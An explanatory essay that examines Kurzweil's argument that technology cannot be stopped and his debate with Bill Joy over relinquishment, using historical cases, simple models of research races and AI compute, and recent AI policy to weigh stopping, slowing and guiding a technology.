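# Can technological development be guided or stopped? Kurzweil's argument and the historical record

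## What would it mean to stop, slow or guide a technology?

Technological restraint means that people who could develop or use a technology decide not to, or to wait. Historians, lawyers, engineers and philosophers disagree about how often this happens and how long it lasts. Technological determinists hold that technology develops by its own logic and that societies adapt to it more than they choose it. Others think that people do choose, and could have chosen differently. The question becomes practical whenever a new technology looks dangerous, and artificial intelligence (AI) has been one of the main cases for the past 25 years.

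The words "who could" narrow that definition. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), lists many technologies that came late or never came, and not all of them are cases of restraint in this sense. People had been weaving for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it, so the delay was not restraint. By contrast, English inventors and investors left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. This counts as restraint, because they could have built the sawmills and chose not to.

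### Kurzweil and Joy

Much of the modern debate goes back to an exchange between two American technologists. One of them is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor born in 1948. He led the development of the first software that could read printed text in any ordinary typeface, and in 1976 he unveiled a machine that used it to read aloud to blind people. In his books since 1990, he has forecast that computers will match and then exceed human intelligence.

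Bill Joy, born in 1954, led the design of the operating system Berkeley Unix. Dixon (2000) writes in *Manifest Technology* that it became the standard in education and research. Joy then co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems in 1982 and became its chief scientist in 1998.

The exchange between Kurzweil and Joy began in a bar at Lake Tahoe in the autumn of 1998, when both were attending the Telecosm conference. Mind Matters' *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2021) describes a panel there on Kurzweil's forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *The 21st Century*, Kurzweil (2001) remembered talking there with Joy and the philosopher John Searle, and guessed that the conversation had set Joy on his later course. According to Dixon, Joy was alarmed by Kurzweil's claim that the rate of technological change is itself growing exponentially, which put science-fiction scenarios within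 the next few decades. Joy gave a short talk on the dangers to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, which the Academy later printed as *Technology and humanity reach crossroads*. *Wired* published a much longer version in April 2000 as "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us".

That essay proposed relinquishment, Joy's word for giving up research in a whole field because its products would be too dangerous. He had in mind genetics, robotics (including machines more intelligent than people) and nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms. The futurist Max More replied within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), and Kurzweil published his own answer that October. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil told a panel that Joy's essay had prompted about ten thousand articles.

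Kurzweil and Joy agreed on more than this suggests. Both expected the dangerous technologies to work, and Kurzweil often defended Joy's forecasts against sceptics on panels they shared. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) traced their disagreement to how finely one should divide technology before giving any of it up, and he asked for a division that is "both feasible and desirable". Feasibility and desirability are separate tests, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

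### What can be stopped, and how firmly

A technology such as a new medicine can be stopped or slowed at four stages. During research, chemists study how a molecule acts on cells, and an ethics committee can refuse to allow the experiment. During development, a company turns the molecule into a pill with a known dose, and it can drop the project. During deployment, doctors prescribe the pill, but a regulator can prevent this by refusing to license it. During the last stage, spread, other manufacturers learn to make the pill and other people get hold of it, but patents and prescription rules hinder this.

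Halting a technology at one stage leaves the earlier work intact. If a regulator refuses to license a new chemical, chemists still know how to make it, and a later regulator can quickly reverse the decision. Stopping the research is more thorough but far less precise, because nobody yet knows which experiments will lead to a harmful product and which to a cure.

Halts also differ in strength. Governments intend the ban on leaded petrol for cars to be permanent. A pause, or moratorium, lasts for a set time or until somebody meets a condition. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, aviation authorities grounded the type in March 2019 and let it fly again only after Boeing had changed the flight-control software. Other measures slow or steer a technology without halting it. Compulsory drug trials delay medicines by years, though that is not their purpose. Laws that require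 seat belts change how cars are built without reducing how many are made.

People who talk about "slowing AI" may mean any of the three milder options. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, separates them in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Progress in general could slow, for instance because funding fell. Researchers could move from riskier work to safer work, which is steering. Or they could halt a category of work until they have strong confidence that it is safe, which is a conditional pause. Grace adds that some systems might be inherently unsafe, in which case the condition would never be met and the pause would become a ban without anyone deciding on one. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay defines "restraint" more strictly than most, as withholding a technology indefinitely, and treats delay as something less.

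The strength and breadth of a restriction are independent. The oil and car industries survived the permanent ban on one petrol additive, but a six-month pause on every clinical trial in the world would do much more damage.

### Three claims that people run together

People often say "you can't stop technology" to mean one of three different things: that nobody can stop it, that nobody should, or that the sensible course is to guide it. Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the others.

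Editing the genes of human embryos produces children who carry the change and can pass it on. Grace points out that countries barely pursue it, although they have made no explicit agreement to abstain, and that a man who tried it on babies in China went to prison. Three hypothetical people could hold different views about it. A doctor would end it tomorrow if she could, but she thinks nobody can stop it for long because some clinic somewhere will offer it, and she expects rules about its use to fail for the same reason. A father with a hereditary disease thinks governments could stop it quite easily, having nearly done so already, but should not, because it might spare his children. He doesn't trust officials to tell good uses from bad ones. A health official is confident that licences could confine it to a handful of fatal illnesses, but she thinks a total ban would hold just as well, and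 she prefers the ban because the descendants cannot consent. The doctor accepts only the claim that the technique cannot be stopped, the father only that it should not be, and the official only that it can be guided.

In practice, people often mix the claim that a technology cannot be stopped with the claim that it should not be. In his talk of November 2000, Kurzweil called Joy's proposal "unrealistic, unfeasible, not desirable, and basically totalitarian". The first two adjectives deny that broad relinquishment would work, and the third denies that it would be good. "Totalitarian" is harder to classify, because Kurzweil seems to concede that a state with enough power over its citizens might manage to stop a field of research, but to object to the state having that power. People who say "it cannot be stopped" often mean "it cannot be stopped by any means that I would accept", which is a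 weaker claim about the world.

Elsewhere Kurzweil separates the question of whether technology can be stopped from whether it should be. In the questions and answers that accompany his *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the questioner suggests that perhaps humanity should not go down this road. Kurzweil answers that it is "a little late for that", and then argues separately that turning back would be the wrong strategy anyway. Maas, in Verfassungsblog, also separates the questions, asking first under what conditions restraint would be desirable and then whether it would be viable.

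Some people now hold the doctor's position. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that some people in the AI safety community very much want governments to act but have given up hope that policy can avert a disaster. Hashim and his co-authors think this is premature. The two sides broadly agree about what would be desirable but disagree about what is feasible, and historical evidence can help to settle that disagreement. It is less help with the disagreement between the father and the official, which is about how much weight to give to a sick child and how much to people not yet born.

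### How an AI model is made and used

Applying any of this to AI requires some knowledge of what there is to stop. A model that answers questions and writes software consists of a very large file of numbers and a program that multiplies and adds them in a fixed order. There may be hundreds of billions of these numbers, called parameters, and nobody writes them by hand.

Training sets the model's parameters, which start out random. A computer feeds in a passage of text, and the model guesses the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The computer measures how far off the guess was, works out which small change to each parameter would have improved the guess, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Further rounds of training strengthen whatever produced useful answers or correct solutions to set problems.

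Running the model, which engineers call inference, is a different operation that leaves the parameters fixed. The program takes a user's question, calculates one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

Compute is the computing power that either operation takes, and engineers often count it in arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and running at about two. So an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need

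$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24}$$

operations to train, while an answer of a thousand tokens would take about $2 \times 10^{14}$. The training run uses as much arithmetic as thirty billion such answers. This is why training a leading model occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, whereas a single copy of the finished model runs on a small fraction of that hardware. (Serving millions of customers at once takes large data centres again.)

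AI could be halted at any of the four stages: research, which is the search for better training methods; development, which is mostly the training run; deployment, which is running the model for users; and spread, which is somebody else obtaining the model file. A ban on new training runs would leave every existing model in use. Switching off a public service would leave the file on the company's disks, so the company could restart the service later. A developer who publishes a model's parameters, making it "open-weight", cannot recall the copies.

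A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable systems of its time. In late 2026 three American companies lead: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three released new flagship models within ten days that November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard. Meta in the United States and Alibaba and Baidu in China also develop and release models. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together released 44 major models in 2026 by 18 November, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026).

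Most of the new flagship models are closed, so customers send their questions to the company's computers and never receive the model file. Baidu, however, published the parameters of a cheaper model that same month. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how a developer can limit deployment alone, after completing the research and training. TecAdmin describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic offers only to organisations that pass its checks and to some corporate customers through a security product. Public proposals also combine stopping with guiding. Those that California unveiled in November 2026, as Hashim and colleagues report, include emergency shutdowns, which are a form of stopping, and independent monitors for the laboratories, which look more like guidance.

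### Why a delay can matter

Grace suspects that many people think delaying AI is pointless if it will eventually arrive whatever anyone does. She calls it a bad mental habit to treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all.

The value of delaying a technology depends on what else happens in the meantime. Suppose amateurs will be able to make a certain virus in 2030, and a vaccine against it will be ready in 2032. Delaying the virus-making technique by two years would close the gap, but delaying all of biotechnology by two years would leave it unchanged, because the vaccine would be late too. Differential technology development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. It can work without stopping any technology permanently, as long as the dangerous ones are delayed until the protection is ready.

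The time gained by slowing a technology may also be wasted. Grace lists the objection that safety research may be most useful just before the dangerous system exists, when researchers can see roughly what they are dealing with, so extra years before that point would help little. She also lists the concern that people alive now may miss great benefits entirely if those benefits are delayed, even though future generations would lose nothing.

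That loss can be large in medicine. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s until the 2000s, while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace rightly cites the ban as evidence that societies slow down valuable technologies out of caution. Nobody knows whether earlier trials would have produced a working vaccine, but one that prevented a tenth of those deaths would have saved about 50,000 lives for each year sooner it arrived.

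## Why did Kurzweil conclude that technological development cannot be stopped?

Kurzweil never laid out his argument as a proof. Its parts turn up in essays, interviews and books over more than twenty years, some of them almost word for word each time. The two fullest versions are "Promise and Peril", his reply to Joy of October 2000, and chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which reuses much of that reply. (By the singularity he means a coming period of technological change so fast that it breaks with all earlier history.) Put in order, the steps are these:

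1. Nobody directs a field such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil describes it as "myriad projects with diverse goals", so there is no central effort to close down.
2. Each project moves forward by small steps, which are harmless in themselves and which have to find buyers.
3. Competition punishes whoever stops. Giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations".
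4. The benefits and the dangers come from the same science, so nobody can give up only the dangers.
5. Information technologies have improved exponentially for a century, and wars and depressions did not interrupt them.
6. Only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop progress on all these fronts, and even then the most dangerous work would continue underground.

Kurzweil concludes that people should guide technology, since they cannot stop it. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he described banning AI and slowing it down as "extremes" and wanted to guide it "in a constructive manner" instead. Most of the steps in his argument concern whether anyone could stop technology. The warnings about economic suicide and underground work also address whether anyone should try, because they describe the harm that trying would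 do.

### Twenty laboratories

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated that tens of thousands of projects were advancing intelligent machines. Only about six high-technology companies went public in 1974, the year he founded Kurzweil Computer Products, and he estimated that the number of such offerings had since risen a hundredfold.

Kurzweil did no arithmetic with this premise, but a made-up case shows what follows from it. Twenty laboratories are trying independently to build the same device. Each succeeds at a rate of 0.05 a year, so any one of them working alone would need 20 years on average. The rates add up, and the expected wait until somebody succeeds is

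$$\frac{1}{20 \times 0.05} = 1\ \text{year}.$$

The director of one laboratory now decides that the device is too dangerous and closes her project. Nineteen remain, and the expected wait becomes $1/(19 \times 0.05) \approx 1.053$ years. She has given up her project to delay the device by about 19 days on average. If her staff find jobs at the other laboratories, she may not have delayed it at all.

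Suppose instead that all twenty laboratories need the same rare microscope, and a government rations it so tightly that each works at half speed. No laboratory closes, but the expected wait rises from one year to $1/(20 \times 0.025) = 2$ years.

| What changes | Combined success rate per year | Expected wait | Chance that somebody succeeds within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1 year | 63% |
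| One laboratory closes | 0.95 | 1 year and 19 days | 61% |
| Ten laboratories close | 0.50 | 2 years | 39% |
| A shortage halves every laboratory's rate | 0.50 | 2 years | 39% |

Kurzweil is right that one conscientious person or cautious company can do very little when many others are close behind. But we can't judge from the number of projects how hard it would be to slow them all at once, because that depends on whether they need the same scarce resource. In 2000 Kurzweil had some reason to think that nanotechnology projects did not, because engineers were shrinking electronics, machines and medical devices by different methods. For AI, specialised chips are an obvious candidate for such a resource.

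The example also assumes that the laboratories are equally good. If one had a success rate of 0.525 and the other nineteen had 0.025 each, the expected wait would still be one year, but closing that one laboratory would add about 13 months. A field can have many projects and still depend heavily on a few of them, which counting the projects would not reveal.

Real laboratories are not independent either. Their researchers read each other's papers and move between laboratories, so closing one may slow the rest by more than the calculation implies. But inventors have often reached the same result separately, as one would expect if Kurzweil is right.

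### The economic imperative

According to Kurzweil, the main force behind all these projects is economic. He expected machines with human-level intelligence to arrive through "millions of small advances", each of which pays for itself. Companies could therefore build such machines just by working on next year's product, even if nobody wanted the final result.

Kurzweil's evidence came from his own company, Kurzweil Applied Intelligence, which sold speech-recognition software. Whenever its engineers made the program slightly more intelligent, sales went up. The company could sell the previous version for perhaps a quarter of the current one's price, and could not even give away the version before that. Three main competitors survived, all with software of about the same intelligence. Others that fell behind, such as Speech Systems, went out of business. Kurzweil thought the same was true of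 every product from bread makers to cars, and that "we would have to repeal capitalism" to stop the process.

The example explains well why a company can't stop by itself, because a firm that skipped one generation would be selling last year's program at a quarter of the price. It gives much less reason to think that a rule binding every firm would fail. If all three competitors had skipped the same generation, none would have fallen behind, and customers would have kept paying full price for the best program available. Governments also banned leaded petrol without ending capitalism.

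Kurzweil's phrase groups individuals, companies and nations together, but their positions differ. A government can impose the same rule on rival companies, whereas no authority can do so for rival nations. His later writing relies more on the case of rival nations. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, adapted from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) argues that AI far beyond human intelligence could decide wars and bring enormous wealth, so military powers will have strong incentives to race for it. He asks whether readers would want their own side to obey a ban on autonomous weapons if an enemy did not. To accept such a ban, a government would need some reason to believe that the enemy was also holding back, which control over its own companies can't provide.

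Besides profit, Kurzweil's argument rests on technology advancing in small steps. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expects genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to arrive through "hundreds of small steps forward, each benign in itself". If every step is harmless, there is never a right moment to object. This is a real difficulty, but legislators regularly deal with versions of it. No single extra kilometre per hour makes a car dangerous, yet countries set speed limits, knowing that the exact number is partly arbitrary. The argument also depends on the steps staying small, and training a leading AI model is a large step that somebody has to decide on and pay for.

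By 2024 Kurzweil was citing the market as a reason for reassurance. Each step towards superintelligence, he writes, is "subject to market acceptance", so developers have strong incentives to make AI beneficial. He also argues that AI will reflect human values because it grows out of the whole economy and so "will *be* us". He had said much the same in 2005, and *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* asked at the time, "But which of us?" It noted that one could defend unregulated nuclear weapons in the same way, because they too are built and controlled by "us".

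I would add only that buyers judge a product by what it does for them.

Motorists in 1960 had good reason to buy leaded petrol, which made their engines run better, but the children who breathed the exhaust had no say in the purchase.

### The same science for cures and weapons

To show that technology's benefits and dangers are inseparable, Kurzweil quotes a long passage by Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, who wanted to abolish industrial society. Kaczynski argued that modern technology is a single system whose parts depend on one another, so people cannot keep the good parts and drop the bad ones. Medicine, for example, needs progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, as well as expensive equipment that only a rich technological society can make. Kaczynski concluded that people should give up all of modern technology. Kurzweil accepts that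 the parts are "deeply entangled" but thinks the good far outweighs the bad, so he would continue developing technology.

Kurzweil's main example is biotechnology. He expected that the methods that produced human insulin and better AIDS drugs would soon let an ordinary laboratory make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. A government that banned those methods would also lose the medicines.

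This argument is convincing about methods and general knowledge but much less so about finished products, since no patient needs the pathogen itself. Kurzweil evidently sees this, because he wants engineers to give up particular designs, such as machines that can copy themselves in the wild. That would be impossible if technology were as indivisible as Kaczynski claimed. Technologies must therefore depend on one another to different degrees, and someone who wants to stop one has to find out how much else depends on it.

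### A curve without wars

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. For instance, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The time it took for speed at a given price to double shortened from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2000.

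Any one method of computing eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil argues that engineers then switch to another. They had already gone from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional chips to come next. The historian Michael Bess objects in *Appendix L* that exponential growth cannot continue in practice, and that Kurzweil's reasoning soon becomes absurd if taken literally. Bess may well be right, but even if growth reached a limit, that would not mean people had decided to stop it.

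On that second possibility, Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations that when he first drew the curve in 1981, he could see no sign of either world war, the Great Depression or the Cold War on it. He said the trend "kind of has a mind of its own".

His own mathematics points to a different reading. In the simplified model that Kurzweil gives, $V$ is the computing power that a unit of money buys, $W$ is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and $N$ is spending on computing. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to the total amount of computing:

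$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V = c_1 c_2 N W.$$

In Kurzweil's model, knowledge grows exponentially if spending is constant. If spending rises exponentially, the growth rate rises too, as on his chart. (His final printed formula for this case has time squared in the exponent, which is slower than the double exponential he describes, but his equations do give a double exponential.) At any moment, though, the growth rate is $c_1 c_2 N$, which is proportional to spending, $N$. If governments halved spending on computing and kept it there, a doubling of knowledge that used to take one year would take two.

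The same model shows why a war might leave no visible mark on Kurzweil's chart. Suppose a war had halved spending on calculating machines for four years, at a time when their power was doubling every three. Knowledge would have grown at half speed, and the world would have lost two years of progress, leaving machines with about 63% of the power they would otherwise have had. But Kurzweil's fitted curve rises by more than fourteen powers of ten over the century. The gap is a fifth of one power of ten, or about 1.4% of the height of the chart, which is too small to notice by eye. A two-year delay can still matter a great deal to people waiting for a vaccine.

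Besides, nobody fought those wars to stop computing. Kurzweil's list of machines includes a British codebreaking computer from the Second World War and the computers behind the first space launches, which were part of the Cold War. Governments paid for both because of these conflicts. The Depression reduced spending in general, but no government was trying to stop people from building calculators. The survival of these trends is good evidence that untargeted disruption doesn't stop technology for long, but weak evidence about a deliberate limit, which governments could aim at computing in particular and keep in place beyond the first few years.

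Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made a related complaint in a June 2002 mailing list post, *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*. He wrote that Kurzweil "believes in the inevitability of his curves, not in activism" and, in their conversations, met any suggestion that people could influence the outcome with "blank incomprehension" (Yudkowsky, 2002). Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil heard such suggestions as a weakness in his case, because a good outcome that depends on somebody doing something might not happen. Yudkowsky had once asked him why machines that thought a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil replied that such machines were another reason to expect Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to stay on course.

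Yudkowsky's account is hostile and too sweeping, and he wanted to speed up the arrival of such machines himself. In "Promise and Peril", Kurzweil asks for ethical guidelines, regulators and defences, and writes that the story of the century "has not yet been written". But Yudkowsky does identify something odd about the curves. Kurzweil accepts that people can affect how safely a technology arrives, though he hardly ever considers that they might affect when it arrives.

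### The totalitarian state and the underground

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that the only conceivable way to stop progress on all fronts would be "a worldwide totalitarian system that relinquishes the very idea of progress". He thought such a system unlikely because cheap communication spreads power. As evidence, he cited the Soviet coup of 1991, whose failure he credited more to a clandestine network of fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers than to Boris Yeltsin standing on a tank.

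Kurzweil's claim that stopping technology would need a totalitarian system is plausible if it means stopping all progress everywhere, since a state would have to watch every workshop and university on Earth. But elsewhere in the chapter he says the same of "broad relinquishment", a phrase he later uses for giving up only certain fields, such as nanotechnology. Stopping a few fields takes less power than stopping everything. How much less depends on the field, because a government can find a particle accelerator more easily than it can find a programmer with a laptop.

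Kurzweil's own book describes several cases in which democracies slowed a technology. He complains that the American drug regulator delays new health technologies by five to ten years, and that one death in a gene-therapy trial can lead to severe restrictions on research. He also says that activists delayed Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop meant to prevent blindness in children, by at least five years. He regards these delays as harmful but temporary. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that only tyranny could hold a technology back. His evidence supports the narrower claim that free societies can delay a useful technology but will struggle to stop it permanently.

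Finally, Kurzweil argues that a ban would make matters worse. If responsible researchers gave up a broad field, in his view, development would go underground, beyond the reach of ethics or regulation, and people such as terrorists would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. The responsible researchers would also lack the tools to build defences. He compares this with computer viruses, which he says programmers have mostly contained because the knowledge needed to fight them is widely available.

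Kurzweil's argument about underground work partly conflicts with the economic imperative. If companies advance technology because customers pay for each improvement, an underground project, which cannot advertise, recruit openly or sell to the public, has lost most of what drove it. Some work would continue, but Kurzweil gives no reason to think it would be "unimpeded" in the wider sense of going just as fast. How much could continue depends on the cost of the technology. A few people with a routine laboratory might be enough to make a pathogen, but they could not secretly build a chip factory.

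The point about defences is stronger, because it holds even if underground development is slow. A small group of criminals could exploit an old technique for which nobody had prepared a response. The comparison with computer viruses makes defence look too easy, though, because a software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, while a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. Kurzweil recognises this difference in his book and blames much of it on regulation, but some delay would remain under any regulator because it takes time to see whether a vaccine works.

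### A softer claim in 2024

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil remains confident in the long trends. Publishers Weekly's reviewer complained that he offered as evidence only his faith in the "inevitable march of scientific progress". But his wording on restricting AI is milder than it was. He now says that it is "very difficult to usefully restrict" any fundamental AI capability, partly because the idea of general intelligence is so broad. A rule against "general intelligence" would have to specify what it forbids, and the same improvement in reasoning may help a program write software, design drugs or plan an attack. "Very difficult" leaves more room for restriction than "inevitable", and he calls it encouraging that governments have begun to write rules and declarations on AI safety.

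He also gives an example that fits poorly with his earlier argument. When he was growing up, most people around him assumed that nuclear war was almost inevitable, and he takes hope from the fact that humanity "found the wisdom to refrain" from it. Several governments had the weapons, rivals to fear and at times a military reason to strike, and no world government prevented them from striking. They kept building the bombs, so they showed restraint only in using them. Still, the example shows that people can be wrong to think an outcome inevitable, even when competition seems to push everyone towards it.

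## How much of a technology can be given up?

Suppose engineers learned to build a microscopic machine that makes copies of itself out of living plants. Governments could ban that machine alone, every machine that copies itself, or all nanotechnology. Kurzweil calls this choice the "granularity" of relinquishment. He would give up the machine that feeds on plants but keep nanotechnology, and he understood Joy to want the entire field ended.

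### Joy's case

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, pointed out that a bomb explodes only once, whereas an engineered virus or a tiny self-copying robot can keep multiplying after its maker has lost control of it. Joy didn't give figures, but simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Destroying 99.9% of a stock of bombs removes 99.9% of the danger, but if a government destroys 99.9% of a population of replicators, the survivors can restore the original number in ten doublings, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. At one doubling an hour, that takes ten hours. Joy told the interviewer Casey Walker that such a disaster could result from good intentions, bad intentions or an accident.

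Joy also thought that far more people would be able to cause a disaster. Building an atomic bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to get, and for years it also required secret information. Chemical and biological weapons programmes usually needed large facilities. Joy expected that with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, knowledge alone would be enough, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

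Kurzweil and Dertouzos debated this in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which hardly changes. But even if the ratio stays constant, wider access raises the risk when one person is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly pathogen if able to. Among a thousand specialists, the expected number of such people is 0.001. Among ten million people with the equipment and the instructions, it is ten.

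Joy accepted much of Kurzweil's account of why these fields advance, including that profit drives them and that progress comes in small steps. This alarmed him because governments had built the older weapons in their own laboratories and could keep the results secret, whereas nobody was in charge of the new fields.

Joy didn't expect defences to work. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had said of Ronald Reagan's planned shield against Soviet missiles that local defences might, at vast expense, let through "only" a few per cent. If 3% of a population of replicators got through, they would be back to their original number after about five doublings. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose book *Engines of Creation* made nanotechnology famous, had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would hunt dangerous replicators. Joy replied that it might attack the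 living world itself. He concluded that defences would come too late and that their side effects would be at least as dangerous as the threat. That is plausible for Drexler's machines, but Joy gives no reason to believe it of every defence, and a stockpile of masks, for example, couldn't attack the people it was meant to protect.

His main precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the treaty of 1972. In his account, the government saw that such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so inventing them would arm its enemies. He took the atomic bomb as a warning. The physicists had started work for fear that Hitler would get the bomb, but they carried on after Germany surrendered because the first test was so close.

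Joy knew that compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors can detect radioactivity, but a laboratory that breaks a ban on dangerous nanotechnology may look just like one that makes medicines. He proposed inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale and covering computer networks as well as buildings. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons, however, provides for no inspectors. Companies would get new protection for their trade secrets in return for allowing inspections. Scientists would follow a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy admitted that these measures would reduce privacy and freedom and that people would resist them. In a news story reposted by IATP, an American farm-policy group, he also doubted that anyone could restrain commercial development.

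Joy's essay never lists what people should give up. He wrote of limiting "certain kinds of knowledge" and thought golden rice was probably a good thing if its developers took care. Kurzweil may therefore be describing Joy's plan too harshly when he says it would abandon entire fields, but Joy invited that reading by not specifying what he would limit.

### Utopia or coercion

Max More thought the plan would fail wherever Joy drew the line. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, he argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that promise cures and military strength, so voluntary relinquishment was a "utopian fantasy". He expected a dystopia if governments enforced it. He pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect.

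Joy had partly answered this before More wrote. The United States gave up biological weapons without worldwide consent. Joy also cited the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American plan of 1946 to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international agency, which would have needed no armed world government. Nobody put that plan into effect, so it shows only that serious people believed in a middle way between unanimous consent and dictatorship. But ordinary law is also a middle way, since countries license explosives without requiring either, although a few people make bombs anyway.

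The few people who would not comply with a ban are the main difficulty for Joy. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, notes that a ban that is 99.99% effective could leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignore it. If one small group is enough to cause a catastrophe, as Joy believed, his remedy needs almost perfect compliance.

More shared Kurzweil's fear that a partial ban would disarm the careful developers and so be worse than none. Whether they are right depends on the odds. Take a 30% chance of human extinction, which is the philosopher John Leslie's minimum estimate and the one Joy quotes. Suppose that a ban has a 5% chance of removing the danger completely. If a failed ban does no harm, trying one cuts the risk to 28.5%. If a failed ban raises the risk from 30% to 32%, trying one leaves it at

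$$0.95 \times 32\% = 30.4\%,$$

which is slightly worse than doing nothing. So for anyone who thinks success unlikely, the decision turns on whether failure backfires, and neither Joy nor More offers much evidence about that.

More also wrote that even if relinquishment made survival more likely, it might not be the right choice for people who value knowledge and progress above mere survival. He saw ageing and death as an extinction that happens to people one at a time, and he wanted technology to end it. Joy would presumably reply that More is free to accept the risk for himself, but that pursuing the technology would impose it on everyone else.

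### Kurzweil's shorter list

Although More approved of Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, he expected reckless developers to refuse even that. Kurzweil's first example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. Under it, nanotechnologists should not develop physical things that can copy themselves in a natural environment. A workshop in Monterey, California, began drafting the institute's guidelines in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay appeared. Jacobstein, who led several later revisions, records that Joy joined a discussion of them in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to buy insurance. In a note to his essay, Joy quotes the argument that no developer could ever cover the loss of the biosphere, so compulsory insurance might have amounted to a ban on the riskiest designs.

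The guideline is attractive because it requires giving up so little. Jacobstein explains that a machine can replicate by itself only if it carries both the equipment to build a copy and the instructions for doing so. Manufacturing doesn't need such a machine. Small specialised devices could work together like robots on an assembly line, and a device removed from the line would be inert.

In the broadcast architecture, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a central computer holds the plans and sends simple commands to a great many tiny builders. Each builder carries out the commands as they arrive and never stores the plans, so it can do nothing by itself. Something similar happens inside a living cell, whose nucleus sends messenger molecules to as many as ten million ribosomes, which make proteins to order. But a whole cell carries its instructions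 with it in the nucleus, and Kurzweil concedes that the method can't make ordinary organisms safe.

These safeguards work much better against accidents than against sabotage. By 2005 Kurzweil admitted that a determined opponent could build replicators that store their own codes, and he compared the problem to copy protection on music files, which people had broken easily. He also made an exception to the Foresight guideline, because he thought defensive machines spread through the environment would eventually need to replicate to keep up with hostile ones. Joy warned that these defensive machines might attack the living world. Kurzweil answered that people are better off with an immune system even though some get autoimmune diseases. But evolution has tested human immune systems over a very long time, and nobody could test a planetary one before switching it on.

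The rest of Kurzweil's programme consists of safety regulation, surveillance and heavy spending on defences. He urged the United States Congress to invest tens of billions of dollars a year, with most of the early money going to antiviral medicines. He also called for random blood tests to catch unknown pathogens and faster approval of new treatments. In an article excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*, he called the development of defences "a race, and there is no alternative". The surveillance would include computers that help the police monitor communications. Kurzweil objects that broad relinquishment would need a totalitarian state, but his own plan would also take away some privacy.

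### The computer virus as a test case

Kurzweil offered the computer virus as evidence that defences can keep up. When self-copying programs first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through. Programmers responded with virus scanners and repairs, and in 2000 Kurzweil put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit of computers and networks. He gave no source for that figure and left it out when he reused the passage in 2005. He answered the objection that computer viruses rarely kill by arguing that people release them more freely for that reason and others respond less urgently, so a lethal threat would meet a much stronger defence.

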